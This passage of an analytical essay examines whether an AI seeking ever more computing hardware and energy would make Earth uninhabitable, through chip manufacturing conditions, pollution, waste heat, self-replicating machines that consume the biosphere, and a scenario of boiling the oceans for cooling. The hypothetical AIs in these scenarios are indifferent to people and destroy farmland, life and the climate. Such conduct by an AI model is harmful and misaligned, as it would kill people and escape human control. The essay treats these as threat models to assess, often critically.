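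Faster parts also make distance matter more. Light travels only 16 centimetres during one tick of the H100's clock, so a fast computer must either be small or have parts that work independently. In *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, Sandberg (1999) studied this problem for "Jupiter brains", hypothetical planet-sized computers. A solid ball of diamond could have a radius of about 9,800 kilometres, somewhat larger than the Earth's, before its own gravity crushed the centre. Light would take 65 milliseconds to cross it, or 65 million ticks of a one-gigahertz processor. A material half as dense would allow twice the radius and four times the mass, but would double the delay.

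Memory is limited by how small a stable bit can be. Sandberg cites an estimate of about ten atoms per bit for a molecular computer, or 5 × 10²¹ bits in a cubic centimetre. Matter as dense as a white dwarf star might hold millions of times more, though it's unclear whether anyone could compute with it.

The physicist Seth Lloyd worked out the extreme case in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000). In quantum mechanics, the maximum rate at which a system can change state is proportional to its energy, so the fastest possible computer would turn all its mass into energy. Lloyd found that a one-kilogram, one-litre computer could do about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second on 2 × 10³¹ bits, at a temperature of almost 600 million kelvin.

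Each bit could flip about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ times a second. Light would travel about a tenth of the width of an atom between flips, so a bit would flip about ten billion times before a signal could reach it from the far side of the machine. Errors would be an even bigger problem, because correcting them means erasing bits and getting rid of the heat. Even if its surface radiated about as much power as the Sun, the machine could erase only about one bit for every ten billion operations, and it would run out of energy in under a billionth of a second unless it was resupplied.

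Nobody expects an AI to build this machine. Lloyd's limits show that the fastest computer physics allows would be very poor at saving energy or correcting errors. An AI's choice of hardware would therefore depend on its work, and it would probably use several kinds. It might choose fast, compact chips for quick decisions and slow, efficient ones for work that can wait, and the two may suit different environments.

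### Better software instead

An AI can also think more by improving its software, which needs no new factories. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), a study led by Anson Ho, estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Doubling a chip's energy efficiency every 2.7 years is a gain of only about 30% a year. At sixfold a year, software would take three years to match the 207-fold gain left in silicon, and a little over eight to match the gap between today's chips and the Landauer limit.

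Software gains have limits too. Davidson and colleagues estimate that better software could still cut the computation needed to train an AI by about 13 orders of magnitude. They estimate that a person's lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ operations, and early in 2025 they guessed that training GPT-6, then a future OpenAI model, would take 10²⁹. Matching human learning would therefore save five orders of magnitude. They add another 4 to 12 because people spend little of their lives in focused study and because evolution is unlikely to have found the best way to learn. The total is 9 to 17, with a midpoint of 13.

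The guess about GPT-6 now looks high for frontier models in general. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the models the company released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. If those models are about as capable as Davidson and colleagues expected GPT-6 to be, the gap with human learning is at most two orders of magnitude. The same method then gives a total of about 10 orders of magnitude. Both figures are very rough, but they are larger than the gap in hardware.

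An AI could improve both software and hardware, and the gains would multiply. If new software lets each chip do six times as much useful work, a chip that used to earn $100 a day might now earn up to $600, which would make building more and better chips more attractive.

Whether this happens depends on how much the AI values extra work. If twice the work is always worth twice as much, sixfold better software makes each added chip worth six times as much. If every doubling of the work adds the same fixed value, better software doesn't change what an added chip is worth, because the chip does more work but each unit of work is worth proportionally less. If the AI has only a limited amount to do, better software reduces the value of new hardware, perhaps to nothing.

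An AI would probably improve its software first, because it can copy a better program to every chip it owns within hours. This might delay a large hardware programme by several years, but it could also make the AI better at designing new chips and the factories to make them. The AI would still need hardware to test new algorithms. Kaplan says that algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in what models can do, but calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

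## Whether conditions good for hardware are bad for life

Step 3 of the argument is that the best surroundings for hardware are ones people can't survive. Landry and Ellen make the most detailed case for this. In *The convergent dynamic we missed*, Ellen writes that making silicon chips takes temperatures above 1,400 °C and that the chips run best in extreme cold. Living bodies would burn or freeze in these conditions. Yen, summarising Landry in *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*, adds that machines would do better without oxygen, which rusts them, and that they might also reduce the water supply.

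All four claims are partly true, but the conditions they describe mostly exist inside a furnace, a chip or a server case. Ellen also accepts that hardware tolerates a much wider range of temperatures and pressures than people do, so machines could work in human conditions even if they worked better elsewhere.

### Heat for making chips

In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 183*, a podcast interview, Landry says that the temperatures needed to make machines start well above 500 °C and only become interesting at around 1,500 °C. This is about right for chips. Factories melt silicon at 1,414 °C, slowly pull out a single large crystal and saw it into wafers. Later steps, such as growing a thin layer of insulation, heat the wafers to around 1,000 °C.

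People already work safely near furnaces hotter than this because insulation keeps the heat in. A hotter planet would barely reduce the heat a furnace loses, which is roughly proportional to the temperature difference across its wall. Raising the outside air from 20 to 50 °C would cut the loss from a silicon furnace by only about 2%.

Most of a chip factory has to stay at a mild temperature. A silicon wafer 300 millimetres across expands by about 780 nanometres when it warms by one degree, and the dozens of layers in a modern chip have to line up to within a few nanometres. Factories therefore keep the rooms where they print the patterns at about 21 °C, with only tiny variations. An AI would have to do the same, whatever the temperature outside.

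### Cold for running them

Cold improves transistors. A transistor that is switched off still leaks a little current, and how much depends on its threshold voltage, the voltage at which it turns on. At 27 °C, each 60 millivolts of threshold cuts the leakage tenfold at best, so a threshold of 300 millivolts cuts it by a factor of 100,000 at best. At −196 °C, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, a tenfold cut takes only 15 millivolts, so the same transistor hardly leaks at all. Electrons also move more easily through cold silicon, and copper wires lose most of their resistance. But thresholds rise as a chip cools, so engineers have to redesign the chip to make it much faster.

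The largest energy saving comes from lowering the voltage, which becomes possible once leakage is no longer a problem. Halving the voltage cuts the energy of each switch to a quarter. But even an ideal refrigerator uses 2.9 joules to move each joule of the remaining heat into a room at 27 °C, which brings the total to 97% of what the warm chip used. A real refrigerator uses more, so the cold chip needs more energy overall than the warm one.

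Data centres therefore run warm. The main standards come from ASHRAE, an American engineering society. AKCP, which sells monitoring equipment, gives ASHRAE's recommended range for air entering servers as about 18 to 27 °C, and Electronics Cooling reports that later classes of equipment may run in air at up to 32 or 35 °C. Upsite's *What You Need to Know About ASHRAE’s Fifth Edition of Thermal Guidelines* (2021), by an engineer who helped write the guidelines, describes lower limits for densely packed servers. Their chips give off more heat than other chips but can get no hotter, so they need cooler air. Liquid coolant can be warmer than air because it carries heat away much better.

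| Equipment | Warmest air or liquid supplied |
|---|---|
| Densely packed air-cooled servers | 22 °C recommended, 25 °C allowed |
| Ordinary air-cooled servers | 27 °C recommended, 32 or 35 °C allowed |
| Nvidia's Rubin AI servers, liquid-cooled | 45 °C |

In Nvidia's Rubin servers, released in 2026, the cooling liquid enters at up to 45 °C and leaves at about 55 °C while the chips run at full speed, according to the company's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub*. Nvidia calls it a "long-standing misconception" that an efficient data centre must be cold. Cooling has historically used up to 40% of a data centre's electricity, and warm liquid can shed its heat through outdoor radiators without refrigeration for most of the year. Uptime Institute's *Next-gen GPUs may not need chillers — but data centers do* (2026) disputes that operators can eliminate refrigeration, and Nvidia also allows for some on the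 hottest days.

These radiators work only if the air is cooler than the liquid, so today's best AI hardware needs outdoor air at temperatures people can mostly survive. The hardware has no similar lower limit on air temperature, and a colder Earth would help it a little. Suppose air 30 degrees colder let a chip run at 50 °C instead of 80 °C. Leakage would fall by a factor of about 2.5. If leakage had been a fifth of the chip's power use, the chip would use 12% less power. An AI could get much the same benefit by building in Siberia or pumping up deep seawater, most of which is already below 4 °C.

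### Oxygen and water

Oxygen reacts with silicon to form a layer of silicon dioxide a few atoms thick, which protects the silicon underneath. Chip makers grow thicker layers of it as insulation. The copper and silver in circuit boards and connectors are more vulnerable. Gases such as hydrogen sulphide, chlorine and nitrogen dioxide corrode these metals, and damp air makes the damage worse.

Operators check for this by hanging strips of copper and silver in the room and measuring how fast they corrode. *General Data Center Environmental Specifications*, from the server maker Supermicro, sets a limit of 300 ångströms (30 nanometres) a month for copper and 200 for silver. At that limit, copper would build up 1.8 micrometres of corrosion over five years, while the copper tracks on a circuit board are typically about 35 micrometres thick. If the strips pass the test, Supermicro accepts a relative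 humidity of up to 70%, which a person would find muggy. Dell advises that an appropriate set of ordinary filters is generally enough to control dust.

Completely dry air lets static electricity build up and damage circuits. Hardware also uses a lot of water. Nvidia's coolant is 75% water, though it circulates in a closed loop. Chip factories repeatedly rinse wafers with water so pure that it is thousands of times less conductive than tap water, and a large factory can use tens of millions of litres a day. An AI might invent a dry process, but with present methods it would be much worse off on a planet without water.

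Chip factories also need far cleaner air than any planet's atmosphere could provide. The strictest class of clean room allows at most ten particles larger than a tenth of a micrometre in each cubic metre, while ordinary outdoor air contains about a billion. Killing every plant would expose more soil to the wind, which would add dust to the air.

### Servers in nitrogen on the seabed

The best-known test of hardware in an atmosphere people couldn't breathe is Microsoft's Project Natick. Microsoft put 864 standard servers in a steel cylinder 12.2 metres long and 2.8 metres across, filled it with dry nitrogen at atmospheric pressure, and lowered it to the seabed off Orkney, Scotland, in June 2018. The servers drew 240 kilowatts in total, and seawater carried away the heat. Nobody touched them until Microsoft raised the cylinder in July 2020.

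Data Center Dynamics' *Microsoft confirms Project Natick underwater data center is no more* reports that six of 855 submerged servers (0.7%) failed in 25 months and eight days. Eight of 135 servers (5.9%) failed in an ordinary data centre, so the underwater failure rate was about one-eighth as high. ITPro's *Microsoft retrieves underwater data centre after two years* instead reports eight failures out of 864, which would still be a large improvement.

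The difference is unlikely to be luck. If both groups were equally reliable, the land servers would have eight or more of the 14 failures only about once in 7,000 trials. But with so few failures, the true ratio of the two failure rates could be anywhere from about three to more than twenty.

The cause of the difference is much less clear. The submerged servers had nitrogen instead of air, no humidity, steady temperatures and no technicians to bump into them. When Microsoft announced the results, its team suspected that the nitrogen and the absence of people were the main causes, but still had to "figure out what exactly gives us this benefit". heise online's *Microsoft no longer sinks servers in the sea* reports that both groups used the same hardware. A reader commenting on Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft shelves its underwater data center* asked whether they also had similar workloads, which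 matters because the land servers sat beside machines running Microsoft's cloud business. A third group, sealed in nitrogen on land but otherwise treated like the other land servers, would have helped to separate the causes.

Even if the nitrogen caused the entire difference in failures, the benefit would be modest. At the rates Data Center Dynamics gives, about 14% of servers on land would fail in five years, compared with under 2% of submerged ones. If nobody repaired anything and servers failed at a steady rate, the submerged group would do about 6% more computing over that time.

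That wasn't enough to keep the project going. Noelle Walsh, who runs Microsoft's data centres, told Data Center Dynamics that Natick had worked but the company wasn't building undersea data centres anywhere. Mark Seymour, an engineer quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft scrapped its 'Project Natick' underwater data center trial*, thought the difficulty of servicing and upgrading submerged machines outweighed the easy cooling. Chinese companies have continued with similar projects. An AI with robots and standardised parts might care less about access than Microsoft did, so the cancellation is weak evidence of what it would choose.

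### A wall or a planet

The main objection to step 3 is that when hardware needs special conditions, enclosing it is nearly always cheaper than changing the planet. Natick gave its servers an oxygen-free atmosphere without reducing the oxygen available to anyone else. Chip makers have already gone further. They used to keep whole rooms at the highest standard of cleanliness, but now they move wafers between machines in sealed pods, so the rest of the room can be dirtier.

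A steel case the size of the Natick cylinder, with walls two millimetres thick, would weigh about 1.9 tonnes. The walls could be this thin on land because they wouldn't have to withstand the pressure of the sea. A billion of these cases would take about one year of the world's steel output and hold computers using 240 trillion watts, 12 times the power humanity uses today. The nitrogen to fill them is easy to get because it makes up 78% of the air.

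Removing the oxygen from the atmosphere, by comparison, would mean absorbing about 1.2 million billion tonnes of it. Doing this by rusting iron would take 2.8 million billion tonnes of iron, or about 1.5 million years of steel output. With that much iron, an AI could instead build cases for computers that used 2,000 times as much power as all the sunlight reaching the Earth. It would therefore run out of energy to run more computers long before changing the air was worthwhile.

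Killing the plants would not remove the oxygen quickly. Turning all the carbon in living things and soils into carbon dioxide would use up less than 1% of the oxygen in the air. Reactions with rocks and volcanic gases would then take millions of years to remove the rest.

Walls also take resources to build, and across trillions of machines, even a small amount per machine could be worth avoiding. But an AI looking for cold, dry or airless places can find them at the poles, in the deep sea or off the planet, though a vacuum makes it harder to shed heat and provides no shielding from radiation.

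Jim Rutt, who hosts the podcast, raised a related objection with Landry. He guessed that all the world's chip factories would fit into less than 100 square miles and all its data centres into 1,000. Together, those areas are about 0.002% of the Earth's land. Rutt thought the facilities would take far more than a century to cover a significant share of the Earth. He also pointed out that farming has done far more damage to other species with relatively simple technology.

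### What gets out

Landry replied that factories can poison the planet without covering it. Lead, plastics and radioactive material have spread everywhere from a limited number of sources, and a chip factory also depends on mines and exotic chemistry on several continents. Landry expects such pollution to become deadly to all cellular life within about a thousand years.

This reply is stronger than the claims about heat and cold, because an AI has different reasons for keeping things in than for keeping them out. Insulation around a furnace saves the owner fuel and a filter on a server room protects the owner's servers, but a filter on a factory chimney mainly benefits people downwind. An AI that cared only about its hardware would install the first two but not the chimney filter. Selection of side effects could produce the same result without any AI choosing it.

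A leak matters more when the pollutant lasts longer. If a factory releases a tonne a year of something that survives for ten years on average, the amount in the environment levels off at ten tonnes. Chip factories use carbon tetrafluoride gas for etching, and aluminium smelters give it off. It lasts about 50,000 years, so it accumulates on any timescale people care about.

Carbon tetrafluoride is a greenhouse gas thousands of times stronger than carbon dioxide. Vermeer's team at RAND thought that a few hundred megatons of such gases would make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The world now releases roughly 15,000 tonnes of carbon tetrafluoride a year. If that grew by 5% a year, the total would pass 300 megatons in about 140 years. This is well within Landry's thousand years, but it assumes that an industry grows a thousandfold without anyone changing its processes to limit emissions. Factories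 can already destroy most of the gas by burning it before it escapes.

An AI would have its own reasons to control some pollution, since hydrogen sulphide corrodes circuits and hotter air makes chips harder to cool. The worst pollutants for people would be those that don't harm hardware, such as many long-lived poisons in soil and water. These would build up as waste of no use to the machines, much as oxygen built up as waste from cyanobacteria.

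In *Transcript of EP 181*, the first half of his interview on The Jim Rutt Show, Landry argues that all technology is toxic because it moves materials in one direction, from mine to machine to landfill, leaving too little in one place and too much in another, while living systems recycle their atoms. This describes most present industry fairly well, but technology doesn't have to work this way. Companies dig up new ore because it's cheap, and melting down old aluminium takes only around 5% of the energy needed to make it from ore. An AI that had used up the best ores would have good reason to recycle its own metals, but much less reason to recover thinly spread poisons that contained nothing it needed.

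Rutt also answered that exponential growth always stops somewhere, and that people could choose to stop it by capping energy use. Landry agreed that such a choice was the real remedy, but warned that technology no longer depends on what people choose to buy once it creates its own demand.

### Lovelock's cool planet

James Lovelock took almost the opposite view to Landry's in *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (2020), an extract from his book *Novacene*. Lovelock proposed the Gaia hypothesis, which holds that living things collectively keep the Earth fit for life. He used "cyborgs" to mean self-sufficient beings made of engineered materials, and expected them to become far more intelligent than people. But the Sun is slowly getting hotter, and he argued that "initially at least" cyborgs would need people and the rest of the living world to keep the Earth cool, so they would have no reason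 to go to war with us.

The cooling he had in mind comes mainly from removing carbon dioxide. Tiny sea creatures lock it in their shells, which eventually become chalk and limestone, and plants take it from the air. In another of his examples, reported by NZ Herald, a conifer stays cooler than a slate roof on a hot day because it evaporates water. He thought silicon life could not do this cooling alone.

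Lovelock, in another extract, *Gaia's Fever*, put the limit for any kind of life on an ocean planet at an average of 47 °C, against about 15 °C today. He applied the limit to silicon-based intelligence as well. Chips can work at 47 °C, but a hot ocean puts more water vapour into the air, which traps more heat and evaporates more water, until the planet ends up like Venus. Ordinary chips would fail there. NASA engineers have kept silicon carbide circuits working for 60 days in a chamber that imitated the surface of Venus, at about 460 °C, but those circuits are far simpler than an AI chip.

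Lovelock was therefore right that machines on Earth would share people's interest in avoiding a runaway greenhouse. The Sun brightens by only about 1% every 100 million years, so that alone would not require them to act soon. Lovelock saw a more immediate danger that an asteroid or a huge eruption might disable the living systems that cool the planet while it was already warm.

But an AI could cool the planet without living things. In 1991 the eruption of Mount Pinatubo put about 15 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the upper atmosphere and cooled the Earth by around half a degree for about a year. A shade in space would last longer. Blocking 2% of sunlight would roughly cancel the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, and would take at least 2.5 million square kilometres of material. If the shade were made of film as light as that in Garrett's design for cold computers, it would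 weigh about 13 million tonnes, plus whatever it needed to stop sunlight pushing it out of place. This is far more than people can launch today, but small compared with the other projects the argument involves.

Powell (2019), in *Cyborgs will replace humans and reshape the world, famed scientist says*, reports that Lovelock suggested cyborgs might cover large areas of the Earth with mirrors. Lovelock also imagined them later replacing plants with silicon equivalents that generate electricity, and wrote that "organic Gaia will probably die". So by his own account, the machines would protect organic life only until they had something better to replace it with.

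Developing technology to replace what ecosystems do might take a while. University of Guelph's *The Conservation Conversation* (2026) describes a review that concluded technology can do this "partially, and not without risk". Robotic bees, for example, can move pollen but don't support the rest of the ecosystem as real bees do. An AI unsure whether its mirrors would work would be wise to keep the forests and plankton alive in the meantime. But many of the services that are hardest to replace, such as pollination, help feed living things, and an AI could do without them.

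Even an AI that relied on living things for cooling would need plankton and trees more than it needed people. Because heat harms both hardware and life, it would have a reason to keep the Earth from getting too hot, but Lovelock's argument gives it no reason to avoid making the Earth too cold.

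## Energy supply and waste heat on Earth

An AI that seeks more computing power will also seek more energy, and nearly all the energy it uses on Earth will end up as heat here. More efficient chips reduce that heat only if the AI has a limited amount of work to do. If it uses all the power it can get, more efficient chips let it compute more but don't reduce the heat. Even a computer at the Landauer limit turns every joule it uses into heat.

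So far, demand for AI has grown faster than its efficiency. The International Energy Agency reports in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026) that the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year. Data centres still used 17% more electricity in 2025 than the year before, and those built for AI used 50% more. If the energy per task fell exactly tenfold, the AI data centres did the equivalent of 15 times as many tasks. The growth came partly from new users and partly from harder tasks, such as making videos or running agents, which can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short text answer.

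AI can also save energy elsewhere in the economy, as Zhu and Zhu expect it to do at first. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses could save 13 exajoules (13 × 10¹⁸ joules) a year by 2035, nearly four times the electricity it expects data centres to use in 2030. But it also estimates that faster economic growth from AI could raise the world's energy demand by 1 to 4%, or roughly 6 to 25 exajoules, which could easily cancel out the savings.

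### The Earth's energy budget

The Earth receives about 340 watts of sunlight per square metre, averaged over its whole surface and over day and night. It reflects 30% of this and absorbs the other 238 watts. To stay at a steady temperature, it has to radiate the same amount back into space as infrared light.

| Flow of energy | Total | Average per square metre |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight the Earth absorbs | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ W | 238 W |
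| Extra heating from greenhouse gases people have added | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ W | 2.7 W |
| Energy plants capture by photosynthesis | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ W | 0.3 W |
| Heat leaking from the Earth's interior | 4.7 × 10¹³ W | 0.09 W |
| All human energy use | 2 × 10¹³ W | 0.04 W |
| Data centres in 2025 | 5.5 × 10¹⁰ W | 0.0001 W |

*Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) is the source of the greenhouse figure, and *Nanomedicine, Volume I* (Freitas, 1999) is the source of the photosynthesis figure. The IEA puts data centres' electricity use at 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, an average of 55 gigawatts, and expects about 950 terawatt-hours in 2030.

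Data centres account for about 0.3% of the energy people use, and all human energy use heats the planet about a seventieth as much as the greenhouse gases people have added to the atmosphere. Today, the carbon dioxide from a data centre's power supply affects the climate far more than the heat from its chips. Direct heat would become a serious problem only if energy use grew enormously.

### A thousand times more power

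Suppose AI-run industry raises energy use a thousandfold, to 2 × 10¹⁶ watts, without using sunlight. Its waste heat would add 39 watts per square metre to the 238 the Earth already absorbs from the Sun. Radiated heat rises with the fourth power of temperature, so the Earth's temperature must rise by a factor of (1 + 39/238)^¼, or about 1.039. Seen from space, the Earth radiates like an object at 255 K, and 3.9% of that is about 10 °C. Balbi and Lingam apply the same factor to the average surface temperature, 288 K, which gives 11 °C.

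Feedbacks would probably make the real warming much greater. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and melting ice exposes darker ground and sea. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds about 3.9 watts per square metre and eventually warms the surface by around 3 °C, three times as much as it would without these feedbacks. A thousandfold rise in power use would add about as much heat as ten such doublings. If each had the same effect, the total warming would be about 30 °C, though the scaling may not hold in a climate so different from today's.

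Beyond a certain point, the Earth also can't restore the balance by getting a little warmer. Once the air is hot and wet enough, water vapour blocks most of the infrared light from the surface, and the planet can radiate only about 280 to 300 watts per square metre however hot the ground becomes. Extra heat of 40 to 60 watts per square metre, roughly 1,000 to 1,600 times today's energy use, could therefore start the runaway greenhouse that Lovelock described. Dry air over deserts lets more heat escape, so the threshold may be somewhat higher.

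Serious damage would begin much earlier. Freitas, who studies nanotechnology, took 10¹⁵ watts as a fairly generous limit on what civilisation could release without upsetting the climate. This is about 50 times today's energy use and would add 2 watts of heating per square metre, a little less than the greenhouse gases people have already emitted add. Freitas also mentions speculation by climatologists that twice as much heat might melt the polar ice caps. People could survive that, but at a thousand times today's energy use they could not survive, except perhaps in the coldest places or in cooled shelters.

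### How long growth could continue

The astrobiologists Balbi and Lingam asked how long a civilisation could keep increasing its energy use before its planet became uninhabitable. They set one limit at a rapid rise of about 6 °C, which might be enough to make ecosystems collapse worldwide. They set another at about 42 °C, when so much water vapour would reach the upper atmosphere that the planet would gradually lose its oceans to space. They also cited an earlier estimate that warming of 12 °C could make large parts of the Earth too hot for most mammals, including people, but suspected that this limit was too high because species depend on one another.

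They found that if energy use grew by 1% a year, a planet would become uninhabitable within roughly 1,000 years of the start of that growth, which they date to about 1800 for humanity. The table applies their formula to today's energy use. It also adds the 12 °C level and the boiling point of water to the two temperature levels they chose. Growth of 2% a year is close to the average since 1800.

| Warming before feedbacks | Energy use compared with today | Time at 2% growth | Time at 15% growth |
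|---|---|---|---|
| 6 °C | 520 times | 320 years | 45 years |
| 12 °C | 1,080 times | 350 years | 50 years |
| 42 °C | 4,400 times | 420 years | 60 years |
| 85 °C (surface at 100 °C) | 11,000 times | 470 years | 67 years |

The formula leaves out the runaway greenhouse, so the planet could reach the last two levels at much lower energy use. But this hardly changes the dates, which depend far more on the growth rate. At 15% growth, energy use doubles every five years, so a limit ten times lower arrives only 16 years sooner. Balbi and Lingam can therefore use a simple climate model and still get roughly the right dates.

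The table includes 15% annual growth because Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, use it to argue that AI could heat the Earth to the boiling point of water in 67 years instead of 1,000. They take the rate from the recent growth of data centres' electricity use but apply it to all the energy people use, including fuel for cars, ships and steel furnaces. If only the 55 gigawatts that data centres used in 2025 grew by 15% a year, it would take 92 years to cause 12 °C of warming and 109 years to bring the surface to 100 °C.

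Correcting the starting point therefore delays the disaster by only about 42 years. The weaker assumption is that data centres' energy use could grow by 15% a year for a century, which would multiply it more than a millionfold. The IEA's projection for 2030 implies growth of about 14% a year, so the rate is reasonable for the next few years. Nachtrieb and Smith themselves list several things that could slow growth after that, including higher electricity prices, more efficient hardware and a shortage of training data.

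They also ran a simulation in which AI's energy use grows by 15% a year and everything else by 2%. Solar panels cover the Earth's surface by about 2100, and fusion then meets demand until the oceans run out of fuel in 2200. The simulation leaves out the climate, but by their own formula for waste heat, the planet would reach 100 °C about a century before the fuel runs out.

### The 6.5-year countdown

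*The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) gives a much earlier date, arguing that the Earth will cross a critical threshold in less than 6.5 years. It proposes adding AI's heat to the "planetary boundaries", nine limits on environmental damage that a group of scientists suggested in 2009.

The threshold is 1.5 °C of warming since pre-industrial times, and they estimate that 0.3 °C remains. They also estimate that warming the climate system by 1 °C takes 4.76 × 10²³ joules, so 0.3 °C takes about 1.42 × 10²³ joules. The Earth now absorbs about 2.19 × 10²² joules a year more than it radiates. At that rate, it would absorb enough heat to reach the threshold in about 6.5 years.

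This calculation doesn't include a growth rate for AI. Almost all the heat in it is solar energy that the Earth doesn't radiate away, mainly because of greenhouse gases, and Zhu and Zhu accept that AI's own heat is "currently a minor factor". Data centres used 1.75 × 10¹⁸ joules of electricity in 2025, less than 0.01% of the annual energy imbalance. Eliminating the heat from that electricity would extend the countdown by about four and a half hours.

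They also suggest that uncontrolled AI growth could cut the time to reach the threshold to four or five years. To reach it in five years, AI would have to release an average of about 2 × 10¹⁴ watts, ten times current human energy use. The IEA expects data centres' electricity use to only double by 2030.

Even as a forecast of ordinary global warming, 6.5 years is probably too short. The same figures imply that the Earth is warming by 0.46 °C a decade, while recent measurements show a rate of around 0.27 °C. Much of the extra heat goes deep into the ocean, where it does little to warm the surface. Governments agreed on 1.5 °C as a target to limit climate damage. Passing it makes some irreversible changes more likely, but unlike Zhu and Zhu, most climate scientists don't expect it to trigger the collapse of the whole global ecosystem.

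Zhu and Zhu's general idea is still sensible, because a civilisation that kept increasing its energy use on Earth would eventually reach a limit on waste heat. Their earlier paper shows this limit on a graph without giving it a value. Freitas's 10¹⁵ watts would be a reasonable value, and at that level AI's heat is a problem for a world with vastly more industry than today's.

### Where the energy comes from

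Power plants that run on coal, gas, uranium or fusion fuel add heat to the Earth by releasing energy that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel. Satellites that collected sunlight and beamed the power down would also add heat, because most of that light would have missed the Earth. A fuel-burning or nuclear plant that turns 40% of its heat into electricity adds 2.5 watts of heat for each watt of electricity, since the electricity also becomes heat once someone uses it.

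Solar panels on the ground mostly use light that would have warmed the Earth anyway, which is why Zhu and Zhu call solar power "thermodynamically safe". Panels usually add some heat, though, because they are darker than the ground they cover. Balbi and Lingam calculate that if perfectly black, perfectly efficient panels replaced a surface that reflected 30% of sunlight, they would add 0.3 watts of heat for each watt of power.

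Real solar panels add heat when placed on bright ground because they reflect less sunlight than the ground does. Suppose a desert reflects 35% of the sunlight that falls on it, and panels that turn 20% into electricity reflect only 5%. Each watt of electricity then comes with 1.5 watts of extra heat, more than half of what a nuclear plant releases per watt. Panels floating on the dark ocean would add almost none.

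The IEA's *Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources* (2026) reports that in 2025, for the first time, solar power contributed more than any other source to growth in the world's energy supply. If AI's growth continued to rely on solar panels, heat would be less of a problem, but finding enough land would be harder. Panels with 20% efficiency produce 40 watts per square metre from an average of 200 watts of sunlight. Supplying 33 times today's energy use would take as much land as all the world's crops. Covering every continent would supply about 300 times today's use, and reaching a thousand times would mean covering the oceans too.

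If an AI covered farmland with solar panels, people would run out of food long before the panels overheated the planet. The AI could avoid farmland for a while by building in the Sahara, which is sunnier than most places and, if covered with panels, could supply more than 20 times today's energy use. But an AI that didn't care about people would have no reason to build only in the desert.

An AI could also make its panels copy themselves. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (Freitas, 2000) quotes Eric Drexler, who designed the rod computer mentioned earlier, warning that artificial plants with leaves no better than ordinary solar cells could crowd out real plants and fill the biosphere with "an inedible foliage". The artificial plants would capture about 20 times as much of the sunlight as crops do, which would be a large advantage if they could get the materials to grow.

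### Machines that eat the biosphere

Freitas was mainly concerned with "ecophagy", in which tiny machines consume living things and turn them into more machines. Living things would be useful to such machines because they contain both carbon to build with and energy to run on, while ordinary rock has little of either. He estimated that a simple machine would need at least 70 million atoms and could copy itself in about 100 seconds. Without other limits, the descendants of one machine could consume all life on Earth in a little over two hours.

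Waste heat limits how fast self-replicating machines could convert all living things into more machines without overheating the Earth. Freitas assumed that the machines would release about 100 million joules for each kilogram they processed, and estimated the mass of all living things at 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms. Half of the conversion happens in the last doubling, so he calculated how long that doubling would have to take to keep the Earth below a given temperature. His simplified model of the Earth starts at 8 °C.

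| Highest average temperature of the Earth | Time for the last doubling |
|---|---|
| 12 °C | 19 months |
| 27 °C | 4 months |
| 100 °C | 12 days |

Machines that let the planet reach 100 °C could therefore finish about 50 times faster than machines that kept warming to 4 °C. Above 100 °C their food would boil, and they might be unable to use chemistry that needs liquid water. Freitas thought even the slower machines would produce enough heat for people to notice early and respond, if people were watching for it and had defences ready.

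More efficient machines would shorten all these times. If they released a thousandth as much heat per kilogram, as Drexler thought might be possible, the last doubling could take about 20 minutes without boiling the planet. Efficiency reduces the total heat here because the amount of biosphere to convert is fixed.

Peter McCluskey pointed out that the machines could kill plants and animals by cutting them up, and leave most of the conversion for later. Everything would be dead before the machines had produced much of their heat. Freitas's calculation therefore limits how fast machines could convert the biosphere, but not how fast they could kill everything in it.

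### Boiling the oceans

The most dramatic version of the heat argument is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about the danger of superintelligence. In its closing scenario, according to The Spectator's review, solar cells darken the sky and crops fail, fusion generators copy themselves every hour, and the oceans boil as the planet reaches temperatures that only machines can stand. Yudkowsky also argued on a New York Times podcast, quoted in *Forget woke chatbots*, that if fusion plants and computing centres kept expanding, the Earth could not radiate the heat fast enough and "the humans get cooked in a very literal sense".

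The oceans contain about 1.36 × 10²¹ kilograms of water, most of it at around 4 °C. Heating a kilogram from there to 100 °C takes about 0.4 million joules, and turning it into steam takes another 2.3 million. Boiling all of it away therefore takes nearly 4 × 10²⁷ joules. If all the sunlight the Earth absorbs went into heating the oceans and none of the heat escaped, boiling them away would take about a thousand years.

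*Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, a page on the book's website, describes the idea as "boiling the oceans as coolant" and refers readers to Freitas's paper on ecophagy, which doesn't support it. Freitas calculates that burning the entire biosphere would release about 10²³ joules, enough to warm the oceans and a layer of rock by about 0.01 °C if the heat spread evenly. That is about 40,000 times too little to boil the oceans, and his machines had a reason to keep the water liquid.

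Fusion could supply the energy. Seawater contains a small amount of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen that can serve as fusion fuel. Nachtrieb and Smith estimate that the deuterium in the oceans could release 1.6 × 10³¹ joules, so an AI could boil the oceans with about one four-thousandth of it.

Using the oceans "as coolant" would make sense for an AI in a hurry. The Earth can radiate heat only so fast, but water can absorb a huge amount as it warms and evaporates. Boiling the oceans away over ten years would let an AI run at about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ watts, a hundred times the rate at which the Earth absorbs sunlight. At the 10 kilowatts per kilogram that Freitas considers typical of working nanomachines, this would take about 1.3 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of machinery, a quarter of the mass of all living things. Fusion generators that doubled every hour could grow from one kilogram to that mass in about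 two days, if they never ran short of materials and could spread fast enough.

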